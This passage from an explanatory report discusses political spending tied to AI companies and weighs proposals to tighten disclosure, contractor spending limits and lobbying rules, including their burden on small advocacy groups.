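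Personal donations complicate the comparison, because a company can stay out of an election while its executives donate. OpenAI says it isn't getting involved in the midterms, while Greg Brockman, its president, gives millions in a "personal capacity". The distinction is legally real, but it probably matters little to a candidate targeted by advertisements funded by such donations.

### Proposals to change the law

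Campaign Legal Center wants rules that make political money easier to trace, and stronger enforcement of the requirement that outside groups act independently of candidates. It ultimately wants to end unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires, which would require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court.

A bill on disclosure alone is more realistic. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026) says that dark money rose from under $5 million in 2006 to $1.9 billion in 2024. The Brennan Center (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill. Earlier versions would have required groups that spend on elections to name anyone who gave them $10,000 or more in an election cycle. Such a rule would probably have revealed who provided the $24 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs.

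Bauer (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, proposes tightening the limits on political spending by federal contractors, since big AI companies sell services to the government. Federal law has restricted such spending since 1940, but Bauer considers it a prohibition "largely in name only". Perplexity, an AI search company and a contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity, according to Transformer. Bauer thinks the courts would give Congress more room to tighten this rule than to limit political spending in general.

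Responsible Statecraft wants to close the loophole for witnesses who testify in a personal capacity, ask witnesses about corporate funding, and extend the House's witness disclosure form to the Senate. Axios' *First look* (2021) described an earlier Republican proposal to make House witnesses list their employers' foreign government donors even when testifying as individuals. Lobbying law may be harder to change. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) found that Congress has shown little interest in revising the law, which largely does not cover social media influencers.

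All these rules could burden small groups more than large firms. If new reports cost $25,000 a year in staff time, they would take up 0.6% of the example charity's budget but 10% of a $250,000 budget. Even if Meta's reports cost 20 times as much, the $500,000 would be about 2% of what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Exempting small groups would help, but a wealthy donor could then split money among several groups small enough to be exempt.

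Besides burdening small groups with paperwork, a rule that makes groups name their donors can expose everyone who supports a small watchdog, while a company that lobbies with its own revenue has no donors to name. Putting the duty on whoever pays would deal with both problems. If any company, foundation or individual that gave more than $100,000 a year for policy work had to report it, the small group would file nothing and its small donors would stay private. The public would learn about OpenAI's coalition and Larkmoor's $3.6 million from the people best able to handle the paperwork. Donor-advised funds would need to name the person who recommended each grant, because large donors would otherwise give through them to avoid reporting.
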